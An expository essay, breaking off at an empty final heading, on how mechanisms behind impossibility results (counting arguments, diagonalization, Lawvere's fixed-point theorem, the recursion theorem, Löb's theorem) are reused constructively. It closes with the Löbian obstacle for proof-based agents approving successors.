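# Turning the mechanism behind an impossibility result into a constructive tool

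## What it means to reuse the mechanism of an impossibility result

An impossibility result is a theorem that no object, program or agent can satisfy every condition on a stated list. Logic, economics, physics and computer science all have famous examples. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting procedure can meet a short list of fairness conditions. The premises of such a theorem are the listed conditions and the proof's background assumptions. Its mechanism is the step or construction in the proof that shows the conditions cannot all be met.

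In several fields, researchers have taken the mechanism that proves an impossibility result and used it to achieve something they wanted, while the theorem itself stayed true. The best-known example is the diagonal argument, which proves that certain lists are never complete and can also be used to write programs that print their own source code.

File compression is an example small enough to check by hand. A lossless compressor turns each file into another file, from which a decompressor recovers the original exactly. No such compressor can shorten every file. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 files that are ten bits long, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 shorter files, counting the empty one. A compressor that shortened all 1,024 would have to turn at least two of them into the same output, and no decompressor could then recover both. The same argument works for every length n, since there are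 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones.

The mechanism here is a counting argument, and it proves more than the theorem needs. It shows that almost no string can be shortened by much. To shorten a ten-bit file by three bits or more, a compressor must output a file of at most seven bits. There are only 255 of those, so fewer than a quarter of the 1,024 ten-bit files can shrink that much. In *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method*, Jiang, Li and Vitányi state the general rule that at least a fraction 1 − 1/2ᶜ of all strings of a given length cannot be shortened by more than c bits.

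This led to the incompressibility method, a way of proving claims about algorithms. It measures a string by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. To prove a claim, one picks an input that has no short description (the count guarantees that one exists), supposes that the claim is false, and uses that supposition to write a short description of the input, which is a contradiction.

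Sorting is the simplest application. Suppose an algorithm sorts n items by comparing two at a time, and makes m comparisons on some starting order. If each outcome is recorded as one bit, anyone who has the algorithm and those m bits can retrace the run and work out the starting order, so m bits are enough to describe it. But n items have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and by the counting argument at least one of them has no description shorter than log₂ n! bits. The algorithm therefore needs at least log₂ n! comparisons on that order. For ten items, any such algorithm needs at least 22 comparisons on some starting order.

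*Encoding Arguments* (Morin, Mulzer and Reddad, 2016) turns the same count into a statement about probability. It shows that if no codeword is the beginning of another, a code saves s or more bits on a randomly chosen item with probability at most 2⁻ˢ. For example, a random string of 1,024 bits has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing twenty ones in a row, because one can save ten bits by recording such a string as the position where the run starts, which takes ten bits, followed by the other 1,004 bits.

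According to *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, none of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity had applications like these in mind. Vitányi (2009), in *Analysis of Sorting Algorithms by Kolmogorov Complexity (A Survey)*, reports that the method has since resolved long-open problems about Shellsort, an old sorting algorithm. He also gives a short proof that Floyd's version of Heapsort, a widely used sorting algorithm, makes on average about half as many comparisons as Williams's original. He acknowledges that other proofs of these theorems must exist and claims only that the method makes proofs easier to find.

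### Three tests for reuse

The theorem about compressors still holds, and the sorting proof depends on it, because the proof would fail if short descriptions were plentiful. Reuse therefore means putting the mechanism to a wanted purpose while the impossibility result stays true and all its premises stay in place. A candidate has to pass three tests.

1. The same step does the work in the impossibility proof and in the new use.
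2. The impossibility result remains true, and the new use keeps its premises.
3. The output is something that somebody wants.

The first test excludes many of the uses people have in mind when they call impossibility results useful. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collect dozens of theorems and value them as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for researchers. A warning can save years of wasted effort, but it depends only on the theorem's conclusion, so any valid proof would support it. Brcic and Yampolskiy also sort the theorems by "mechanism" into five families, such as deduction, tradeoffs and intractability. These families are broad reasons for failure, whereas reuse requires a particular step that someone can take from one proof and apply elsewhere.

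The third test is less clear-cut. A programmer who knows the lower bound for sorting can stop looking for a method that beats it, and the Heapsort proof gives a reason to prefer one version of a program over another. But the lower bound is a negative result, so a sceptic could object that the counting argument has only been used to prove another impossibility. This objection is stronger when a technique only produces more impossibility theorems.

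### Escape

The second test distinguishes reuse from escape, which means avoiding an impossibility result by dropping or weakening one of its premises. Saving a photograph as a JPEG escapes the compression theorem by dropping the requirement that the original be exactly recoverable. Distributed computing offers a more instructive example.

Several computers, each starting with a 0 or a 1, have to settle on a common value by sending messages. All those that decide must decide the same value (agreement), every computer that has not crashed must eventually decide (termination), and both values must be possible outcomes, so that the computers cannot always answer 0 (non-triviality). In an asynchronous network, messages may take any length of time, so a crashed computer looks just like a slow one. In 1982 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol for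 such a network meets all three conditions if a single computer may crash. As Lynch (2025) explains in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, any supposed solution has a point where the decision depends on which of two messages reaches a particular computer first. If that computer then crashes, the others cannot tell which message came first, so they cannot decide differently in the two cases.

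Randomized protocols get around the impossibility result. Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* describes the earliest one, by Ben-Or, which works as long as fewer than half the computers crash. In each round, every computer sends its current preference to all the others and waits only for as many messages as it can count on receiving. A computer that sees a majority for one value announces that value. Any computer that receives an announcement adopts the value, and decides on it once it has received enough announcements. A computer that receives none flips a coin for its next preference. Eventually enough of the coin flips match for every running computer to decide, although in the worst case the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of computers.

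A designer who uses coin flips to get around the theorem must give up both determinism and the guarantee that every run ends. Aspnes points out that if a randomized protocol finished in every possible run, one could replace its coin flips with fixed values and obtain a deterministic protocol that the theorem rules out. The randomized protocol instead terminates with probability 1, which means that endless runs still exist but their total probability is zero.

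People clearly want Ben-Or's protocol, and the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson is still true. But the protocol escapes the theorem rather than reusing its mechanism, because it works outside the theorem's premises and doesn't use the argument about the two messages.

One theorem can support both escape and reuse. In *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors*, Lynch and Sastry (2015) study a different escape, which is to add failure detectors. These components report which computers have crashed, though not always correctly. To explain why a good enough detector makes consensus possible, Lynch and Sastry reuse arguments from the 1982 impossibility proof.

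Philosophers and physicists who ask what impossibility results are good for have mostly described ways to escape them by dropping or changing an assumption. In *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, Del Santo and Gisin (2026) define a no-go theorem, the physicists' term for such a result, as one showing that certain assumptions conflict with a theory's predictions, so at least one assumption must be dropped. In *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023) compare the premises of Arrow's theorem to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem establishes that one setting does not open the lock, and the researcher is free to try others.

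An impossibility result can depend on a premise that nobody wrote down, and an apparent case of reusing its mechanism can turn out to be an escape through that premise. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, describes an escape of this kind. In 1967 Coleman and Mandula proved a theorem by which the symmetries of space and time combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. The theorem stopped most work on the question, but within a few years three groups of physicists had combined the symmetries nontrivially, in what is now called supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had represented symmetries by Lie algebras, one particular kind of mathematical structure, without listing that choice among their five explicit conditions. The three groups used a more general structure, and their first papers did not refer to the theorem.

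### Construction, protection and component

The mechanism behind an impossibility result can be reused for different purposes. One is construction, where the mechanism is used to build something we want. For example, Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the same theorem to show that a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, cooperates with a copy of itself.

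When an impossibility result is used as protection, what is impossible or infeasible for an adversary guarantees something to others. Bell's theorem is an example from physics. Two separated devices that cannot communicate and share only classical information can score at most 2 on a certain measure of correlation, whereas quantum devices can reach 2√2, about 2.83. Del Santo and Gisin note that people can therefore certify quantum behaviour from the observed correlations, without knowing how the devices work. Cryptographers similarly rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

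An impossibility proof can itself serve as a component of an algorithm or another proof. For example, the proof of the lower bound for sorting contains the counting argument used to show that no lossless compressor can shorten every input.

### Provability and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Defining FairBot requires some vocabulary from logic and one game. A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal system for reasoning about the natural numbers, and so about programs. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by modus ponens, the rule that derives "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q". A program can check a proof line by line. Logicians write PA ⊢ P for "PA proves P".

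PA has terms for numbers but not for sentences or proofs, so in 1931 Kurt Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number. Any text file is similarly a string of bits that can be read as a single binary number. Under such a coding, "the number m encodes a proof of the sentence with number n" is a relation between two numbers that a program can check by calculation and that PA can express. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the standard definition of □P, read "box P", as the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that encodes a proof of P".

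□P is easily confused with PA ⊢ P, which is a statement about PA made from outside it. □P is a sentence in PA's own language, so it can appear inside proofs, on either side of an "if … then", or within another box.

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Critch's version uses the following payoffs, with the first player's payoff first.

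| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 2, whatever the other player does. Both therefore have a reason to defect, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. In a single round where neither player can see how the other decides, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

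The players can also be programs that each receive the other's source code before moving. Source code has a code number too, so "Program X cooperates when it receives the code of program Y" is a sentence of arithmetic, and X can search for a proof of what Y will do.

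## The diagonal argument as a limit and as a method of construction

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, it has to prove a sentence about its own source code. Logicians build self-referring sentences and programs with the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used in 1891 to prove that some lists can never be complete. A diagonal argument applies each item of a list to its own position and then changes the result.

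A table with three rows is enough to show the method.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries, from top left to bottom right, are 0, 1, 1. Swapping zeros and ones gives 1, 0, 0, which matches no row of the table because it differs from row 0 in column 0, row 1 in column 1, and row 2 in column 2.

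Counting also proves that a row is missing, since there are eight possible rows and the table has three. But the diagonal identifies a particular missing row, and it also works on an infinite table. Adding 1, 0, 0 as row 3 does not complete the table, because the larger table has a fourth column and so a new diagonal. Higuchi (2026) points out in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that the method tests every new row at that row's own diagonal entry. The diagonal is only the most convenient choice of entries. Yanofsky proves in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that any pattern works if it takes one entry from each column and touches every row.

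### One theorem with two readings

In 1969 William Lawvere proved a single theorem that covers the diagonal arguments of Cantor, Bertrand Russell, Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski. He stated it in terms of category theory, an abstract theory of structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky restates it for ordinary sets and functions.

Let T be a set of labels for both the rows and the columns of a table, and let Y be the set of possible entries. Let f(r, c) be the entry in row r and column c, so that each row is a function from T to Y. A fixed point of a map α from Y to Y is an entry y with α(y) = y.

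**Theorem.** If every function from T to Y appears as a row, then every map α from Y to Y has a fixed point.

**Proof.** Given α, let g(t) = α(f(t, t)). Since g is a function from T to Y, it appears as some row r, so f(r, c) = g(c) for every column c. Taking c = r gives f(r, r) = g(r) = α(f(r, r)), so f(r, r) is a fixed point of α.

The contrapositive is that if some map α has no fixed point, then some function is missing from the rows, and the proof shows that g is one such function. In the small table, α swaps 0 and 1, and g is the row 1, 0, 0. In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (2006, a reprint of the original paper), Lawvere calls the diagonal argument "just the contrapositive of our theorem". The construction that shows a table is incomplete when g is missing can also produce a fixed point. If g is in the table, its diagonal entry is a fixed point of α, and anyone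 who can find the row can read it off.

The theorem assumes that every function appears as a row, but Yanofsky notes that the proof needs only g to appear. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (Roberts, 2021) weakens the assumptions further, requiring little more than a way to duplicate an input so that one label can serve as both row and column.

The table cannot contain every function if some map has no fixed point. Independently proving that such a map exists therefore establishes a limit, because the table must omit a function, while independently proving that the table is complete gives a way to construct a fixed point for any map.

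For plain sets, the constructive reading is trivial. If Y has two or more elements, the map that sends one chosen element to another and everything else to the chosen one has no fixed point. Higuchi concludes that a table of plain sets contains every function only if Y has exactly one element (and T is not empty). The fixed point given by the theorem is then the only element of Y.

To get a useful result, one has to restrict which functions count. Higuchi gives an example in which the entries are sets of whole numbers. A function counts only if every number in its output depends on finitely many numbers in its input and stays in the output when more numbers are added to the input. One can write any such function as a set of instructions, such as "always output 4" and "output 7 if the input contains 1 and 2". Each instruction has a code number, so the function becomes a set of whole numbers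 and can label a row. Every permitted function therefore appears in the table, and each has a fixed point. For example, the function that outputs 0 along with n + 1 for each input number n leaves the set of all whole numbers unchanged. The function that turns each set into its complement has no fixed point, but it isn't permitted, because adding a number to its input removes one from its output.

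Changing the set of entries can also help. The map 1 − x swaps 0 and 1, and it gains a fixed point at ½ once probabilities are allowed as truth values.

### Missing rows

Cantor's theorem uses the diagonal argument to prove a limit. Given a list S₀, S₁, S₂, … of sets of whole numbers, we can build a table with a 1 in row m and column n if n belongs to Sₘ, and a 0 otherwise. Swapping the 0s and 1s on the diagonal gives the set of all n that do not belong to Sₙ. This set is not on the list, so no list contains every set of whole numbers. The same argument shows that no set, finite or infinite, has as many elements as it has subsets. According to Roberts, Cantor originally used the letters m and w instead of 0 and 1.

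Sometimes people want the missing row itself. An algebraic number is a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. For example, √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. Numbers that solve no such equation, like π, are called transcendental. Each polynomial equation has only finitely many solutions, so one can list all the algebraic numbers by taking the polynomials in order of their degree and the size of their coefficients. In Cantor's ordering, the list of algebraic numbers between 0 and 1 starts as follows.

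| Position | Algebraic number | Decimal | Digit on the diagonal | New digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5000… | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.3333… | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | (√5 − 1)/2 | 0.6180… | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 1/√2 | 0.7071… | 1 | 5 |

The rule here is to write a 5, or a 4 if the diagonal digit is already 5. Using only fours and fives avoids numbers with two decimal forms, such as 0.5, which can also be written 0.4999…. The resulting number begins 0.4555 and differs from every number on the list in at least one digit. It is therefore transcendental, and a program can compute any number of its digits.

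Cantor first produced transcendental numbers from such a list in 1874, without using the diagonal. As the blog post *Cantor's Non-Diagonal Proof* (2009) explains, his earlier proof closes in on a number through a sequence of shrinking intervals that exclude the listed numbers one after another. *On an elementary question in set theory*, the paper in which Cantor introduced the diagonal, refers to the 1874 article as the first proof that some infinite sets cannot be listed. Joseph Liouville had already constructed some transcendental numbers in 1844. Gray (1994) showed that Cantor's methods lead to computer programs that generate transcendental numbers, and worked out which ones the diagonal method generates. The diagonal version is also much faster than the one based on intervals.

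In 1921 the mathematician Oskar Perron complained that Cantor's proof that transcendental numbers exist does not specify a single one. The proof he was criticising uses only the conclusion of Cantor's theorem, that the real numbers cannot be listed. The algebraic numbers can be listed, so some real number is not algebraic. Applying the diagonal argument to a list of the real algebraic numbers gives the digits of a transcendental number.

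The same recipe fails for a slightly larger collection. A computable number is one whose digits a program can produce to any desired precision. The American Mathematical Society's *Alan Turing and the Countability of Computable Numbers* notes that the computable numbers include all the algebraic numbers as well as π and e, and that Turing proved them countable, so a complete list exists. But if a program could print that list, another program could compute the altered diagonal, which would be a computable number missing from a list of all computable numbers. So no program can print the list. It is easy to list all programs, but some of them eventually stop producing digits, and no general method can weed those out.

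### The halting problem

The difficulty is a form of the halting problem, which Turing's 1936 work made famous. Suppose there were a program H that takes the number e of any program and any input x, and always correctly outputs 1 if program e eventually halts on x and 0 if it runs forever. A programmer could then use H to write another program, with number p, that runs H on the pair (n, n) when given input n. It halts if H outputs 0 and loops forever if H outputs 1.

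When program p runs on its own number, it halts if H returns 0 for the pair (p, p) and loops forever if H returns 1. H's output is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

The same limit applies to many other questions about programs. One can show this by a reduction, a procedure that turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. Higuchi's example is the question of whether a program outputs 0 on every input. Given a program e and an input x, one can write a new program that ignores its own input, simulates e on x, and outputs 0 if the simulation halts. The new program outputs 0 on every input exactly when e halts on x, so a method for answering Higuchi's question would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends the result to every nontrivial property of the functions that programs compute.

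### Sentences that refer to themselves

In logic, the diagonal lemma uses the diagonal argument constructively. The rows of the table are now formulas with one blank, and the columns are their code numbers. Each entry is the sentence formed by putting the column's number into the row's blank. On the diagonal, each formula has its own code number in its blank.

The lemma states that for every property α of numbers that PA can express, there is a sentence G such that PA proves "G if and only if the code number of G has property α". The lemma's proof constructs G.

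1. Let d(n) be the code number of the sentence obtained by putting the number n into the blank of the formula whose code number is n. A program can compute d, and PA can express it.
2. Let β be the formula "d(__) has property α", and let e be the code number of β.
3. Let G be the sentence obtained by putting e into the blank of β, which is "d(e) has property α".
4. By the definition of d, the number d(e) is the code number of G. So G is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number has property α.

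The sentence G contains a number from which one can calculate the code of the whole sentence. This avoids an infinite regress because G does not contain a full copy of itself.

Several famous limits come from particular choices of α. If α is "no number encodes a proof of the sentence with this code number", PA proves that the resulting sentence G is equivalent to ¬□G ("G has no proof"). If PA proved G, the proof could be verified within PA, so PA would also prove □G. But by the equivalence, PA would prove ¬□G too. A consistent PA therefore does not prove G, which is the core of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If PA had a formula expressing truth for its own sentences, choosing "is not true" as α would give a sentence equivalent to its own negation. Tarski concluded that no such formula exists. Löb's theorem starts from another choice of α.

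Rohit Parikh used the lemma to build a less familiar sentence. For a given number n, let C be a sentence equivalent to "C has no proof shorter than n symbols". If C had no proof at all, it would be true, and PA could prove it by checking the finitely many proofs shorter than n symbols. This is a contradiction, so C has a proof. Yanofsky points out that this argument fits into a fairly short proof in PA. But if PA is consistent, C has no proof shorter than n symbols. So for n = 10¹⁰⁰, one can write down a proof that C is provable, although nobody could ever write down a proof of C.

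### Programs that use their own code

The corresponding result for programs is Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. Terwijn (2024), in *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory*, remarks that its very short proof has "an air of mystery", and explains this by the fact that Kleene first found the theorem in the lambda calculus. In this notation, every expression stands for a function and can be applied to any expression, including itself. For any F, let W be the function that turns x into F(xx), where xx means x applied to itself. Applying W to itself gives WW = F(WW), so WW is a fixed point of F.

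A fixed-point combinator is a single expression that produces such a fixed point for every F. Programmers can use one to define recursive functions in a language without built-in recursion. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* lists these combinators as a positive application of the theorem, but describes many of its applications as negative.

Kleene then translated the argument from the lambda calculus to numbered programs. Let f be any program that always halts and turns program numbers into program numbers. The recursion theorem states that there is a number e such that program e and program f(e) compute the same function. To find e, first define q(x), for each number x, as the number of the following program:

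"On input z, run program x on the number x. If this produces a number v, run program v on z."

Computing q(x) only requires writing this program down, not running it, so the computation always halts. Let b be the number of a program that computes f(q(x)) from x, and let e = q(b). On any input z, program e first runs program b on b, which produces f(q(b)) = f(e). It then runs program f(e) on z. So program e behaves exactly like program f(e).

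The theorem guarantees that for some number e, programs e and f(e) compute the same function, even if e and f(e) are different numbers. They always differ in Higuchi's example, f(n) = n + 1, so the theorem implies that two consecutive programs in the numbering compute the same function. The proof also gives a method for computing e from f.

In practice, the theorem lets a programmer write a program as if its own code number were already available. For a program that prints itself, let f(n) be the number of a program that prints n whatever its input. The theorem supplies a program e that behaves like f(e), and so prints e. One can also write such a program directly. In the programming language Python, a single line is enough:

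```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template with a blank, marked %r. The command at the end fills the blank with the template itself, quotation marks included, and turns %% into a single %. The output is the original line, character for character. As in the diagonal lemma, the program stores a template and uses it twice, instead of storing its whole text.

Yanofsky uses the recursion theorem to obtain a machine that builds a copy of itself, even though its designer would seem to need the finished description before starting. He treats the machine as a program and its description as the program's number. Like this construction, John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, from the late 1940s, uses one description twice. The machine first follows the description as instructions for building the new machine, then copies it into the new machine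 without interpreting it.

### How the halting result and the recursion theorem fit together

The undecidability of the halting problem and the recursion theorem can both be proved with a table that has a row for each program and a column for each input. The halting problem is undecidable because a function built by changing the table's diagonal has no row in the table, so no program computes it. The proof of the recursion theorem relies on the table having a row for every computable function. Both results can hold because the table includes partial functions, which may have no value for some inputs.

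In a table of programs and inputs, the entry in row e and column x is the output of program e on input x, or blank if the program never halts. A single interpreter program can compute every filled entry by running program e on x. Every computable function, including those undefined on some inputs, appears as a row. By Lawvere's reasoning, every computable way of altering the entries must then have a fixed point.

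No number equals itself plus 1, but adding 1 still has a fixed point, the blank entry left by a program that never halts. Let r be the number of a program that, on input x, runs program x on x and adds 1 to the output. The entry in row r, column r must then equal itself plus 1. This is consistent because program r runs forever on input r and never reaches the addition, so the entry is blank.

An alteration without a fixed point would have to turn blanks into numbers, which requires detecting that a computation will never halt. Program p in the halting proof uses H to do this, halting where the diagonal entry is blank and running forever where it is a number. If H existed, the table would contain every computable function and also have a computable alteration with no fixed point, which is impossible. Since the interpreter does exist, H cannot. Requiring every program to halt removes the blanks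 but makes the table incomplete. Higuchi proves that no always-halting program can compute a table whose rows include every always-halting program with outputs 0 and 1.

The recursion theorem reuses the mechanism behind the halting result under the same restriction to computable functions. It could be called an escape only relative to Cantor's theorem, which concerns all functions. The recursion theorem even implies the halting result. Suppose H existed, and let f(n) be the number of a program that, on input z, halts if H answers 0 for (n, z) and loops if H answers 1. The recursion theorem would then supply a program e that behaves like program f(e), and so halts on z exactly when it does not. Yanofsky proves Rice's theorem in a similar way.

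### What each application has to supply

The step common to all these results takes one line, and most of the work in each application is in the other steps. Higuchi's main caution is that Lawvere's theorem provides only the calculation, so each application has to establish its own representation hypothesis, that the rows it needs are in the table. For the diagonal lemma, this means showing that PA can express the substitution function d, and for the recursion theorem, that a program can compute q. In *Hilbert's tenth problem, Gödel's incompleteness, Halting problem, a unifying perspective*, Sayed Ahmed (2018) similarly argues that the coding of statements as numbers and the diagonal step are independent ingredients of Gödel's proof.

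The caution applies to Yanofsky's own proof of the diagonal lemma, which groups provably equivalent formulas and treats each group as a single item. Higuchi explains that this is risky because two equivalent formulas can have different code numbers, so an operation that depends on code numbers may give different results for members of the same group. For example, if the codes are n and m, the property "is equal to n" holds for the first but not the second. The lemma still holds, because the four-step proof above works with individual formulas.

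The scheme also doesn't cover every fixed-point theorem about programs. Marat Arslanov extended the recursion theorem to some functions f that no program can compute unaided, but that a program can compute with the help of a listable set weaker than the halting problem. (A set is listable if a program can print its members one by one.) Terwijn notes that this theorem does not follow Lawvere's pattern. Its proof produces only an infinite list of candidates, at least one of which must be a fixed point. Terwijn has also shown that no program can compute a fixed point for every such f from a description of f.

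## Löb's theorem: the self-trust it rules out and the recursion it allows

PA can check any proof it is given, but there are sentences P for which it cannot prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. In symbols, this claim is □P → P, where □P means "P has a proof in PA" and the arrow means "if … then". The collection of these sentences, one for each P, is called the soundness schema. If the axioms of PA are true, so is every sentence in the schema, but Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA can prove few of them.

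**Theorem (Löb).** If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The converse is trivial, because a system that proves P also proves that anything implies P. So PA proves □P → P for exactly the sentences P that it already proves.

The theorem answered a question from Leon Henkin, as Ahrenbach (2024) recounts in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. If H is such a sentence, PA proves that H is equivalent to □H. PA therefore proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

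### The proof

The proof uses three rules about the box.

| Rule | Statement | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A | PA can verify any particular proof by calculation |
| Distribution | PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | A proof of A → B followed by a proof of A needs only one more line to become a proof of B |
| Internal necessitation | PA ⊢ □A → □□A | PA can itself carry out the argument for necessitation |

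Necessitation applies only to theorems. It does not give A → □A, which fails for sentences that are true but unprovable.

Now suppose PA ⊢ □P → P. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P. In words, L amounts to "if I am provable, then P".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | Choice of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Necessitation on line 1 |
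| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Distribution on line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Distribution on the right-hand side of line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Internal necessitation |
| 6 | □L → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → P | Line 6 and the assumption □P → P |
| 8 | L | Line 7 and the choice of L |
| 9 | □L | Necessitation on line 8 |
| 10 | P | Lines 7 and 9 |

The first six lines hold for every P, even a false one. Only line 7 uses the assumption, to get from □P to P. If PA had a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then P", the same kind of argument would prove every P without the assumption, which is Curry's paradox. PA avoids the paradox because, by Tarski's theorem, it cannot express truth for its own sentences.

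Nothing in the table depends on what the box means. Ahrenbach points out that Löb's theorem holds for any operator that obeys the three rules, in any language that contains sentences like L.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is a falsehood, such as 0 = 1. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which states that PA is consistent. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. Gödel proved this in 1931 without Löb's theorem.

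### Relying on another reasoner's proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what Löb's theorem means for agents that act on proofs in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Weaver restates the problem in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), using a machine that may take a certain action once it has established a sentence A.

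The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same formal system and reports when it has proved A. The report establishes □A. To infer A from this, the machine needs □A → A, which by Löb's theorem it can prove only if it can prove A. It therefore has to fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, even though it has already established that a proof exists. Sometimes, as with Parikh's sentence C, the proof is too long to check.

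Weaver shows that the obvious fix, letting the machine act on □A whenever it may act on A, does not go far enough. The machine might prove "A or □A", which ought to be sufficient, without being able to prove either one alone.

It might also need a statement about all numbers when it can prove only that each instance has a proof. Consistency is an example. The system can prove that, for every number g, there is a proof of "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". If g does not encode such a proof, a finite calculation confirms it, and if g does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. But by Gödel's second theorem, the system cannot prove that no g encodes a proof of 0 = 1.

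Ignoring the boxes altogether would be worse. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the boxes this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

Delegating actions is harder than delegating proofs. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that its action will achieve its goal, and it is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. The agent can prove that whenever the successor takes an action b, there is a proof that "if the successor does b, the goal is achieved". To conclude that the goal will be achieved, the agent has to infer that the proved statement is true, and it has to do this for every action the successor might choose, before seeing any of the proofs. By Löb's theorem, the agent can do this only for actions it can already prove will succeed.

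This is the Löbian obstacle. It also affects an agent that wants to rewrite its own code, because the agent would have to approve the reasoning of its later self. A tiling agent is one that can approve successors of its own design, which can do the same, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

### The descending chain

The direct fix is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA together with every sentence of the form "if PA proves P, then P". Let T₂ add the corresponding sentences for T₁, and so on. If PA is sound, all these systems are sound. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred generations, the successor reasons in PA and cannot approve another agent that reasons in PA.

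Starting with a stronger system only delays the end. Logicians can extend the sequence past the finite stages by numbering the systems with infinite ordinals, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

One could try to avoid the descent by adding a schema that covers the enlarged system itself, including the new schema. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such a schema, but the resulting system proves □P → P for every P. By Löb's theorem it then proves every P, so it is inconsistent.

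Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but thinks they have "a nonstandard flavor", and doubts that a standard solution exists without a fundamental change to the problem.

Weaver's own proposal adds a predicate for assertible sentences, those with a perfect rational justification. In the extended system, A implies that A is assertible, but no axiom gives the reverse. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and an agent may act on the assertibility of A wherever it may act on A, which is enough to handle the case of the assistant.

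For successors, Weaver relaxes the condition for acting. An agent need only prove that it is assertible that it is assertible that … the goal is achieved, with κ₁ layers of "it is assertible that", instead of proving outright that its action will achieve the goal. Its successor must prove the same with κ₂ layers, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The first agent uses up the extra layer in relying on the successor's proof. The equations continue with κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on forever. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of them, since they would have to decrease forever. But any finite number of the equations can hold together, so adding them all causes no contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

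This is an escape in the sense used here, because it changes the condition under which agents act. Ahrenbach describes another escape, for logics of knowledge and belief. Many standard logics of knowledge obey the three rules in the table, with "the agent knows" in place of the box, and also have an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent can reason about self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem then implies that it knows every sentence. Ahrenbach relaxes the axioms to avoid this result.

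### Does trust need the soundness schema?

One published objection accepts Löb's theorem but denies that it creates a problem for agents. People routinely act on proofs without first proving that their reasoning is sound. On this view, soundness is a claim about how formulas relate to the world, so an agent has to assume it to use any proof, including its own. The agent can make the same assumption about a successor's proofs, since they are in the same system.

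Defenders of the obstacle argue that such an agent still cannot approve the successor if the assumption has no effect on its decisions. If the assumption becomes an axiom, the agent is reasoning in T₁ and can approve only successors that reason in T₀. The agent could instead accept any valid proof, whoever found it, which works for an assistant that hands over its proofs. But switching on an independent successor is also an action, so an agent that needs a proof before every action needs one before switching it on.

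The reply holds for the kind of agent Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described. The objection is correct that the obstacle comes from combining Löb's theorem with the requirement that an agent prove its actions will succeed, so an agent without that requirement need not face it.

### Löb's rule for recursive programs

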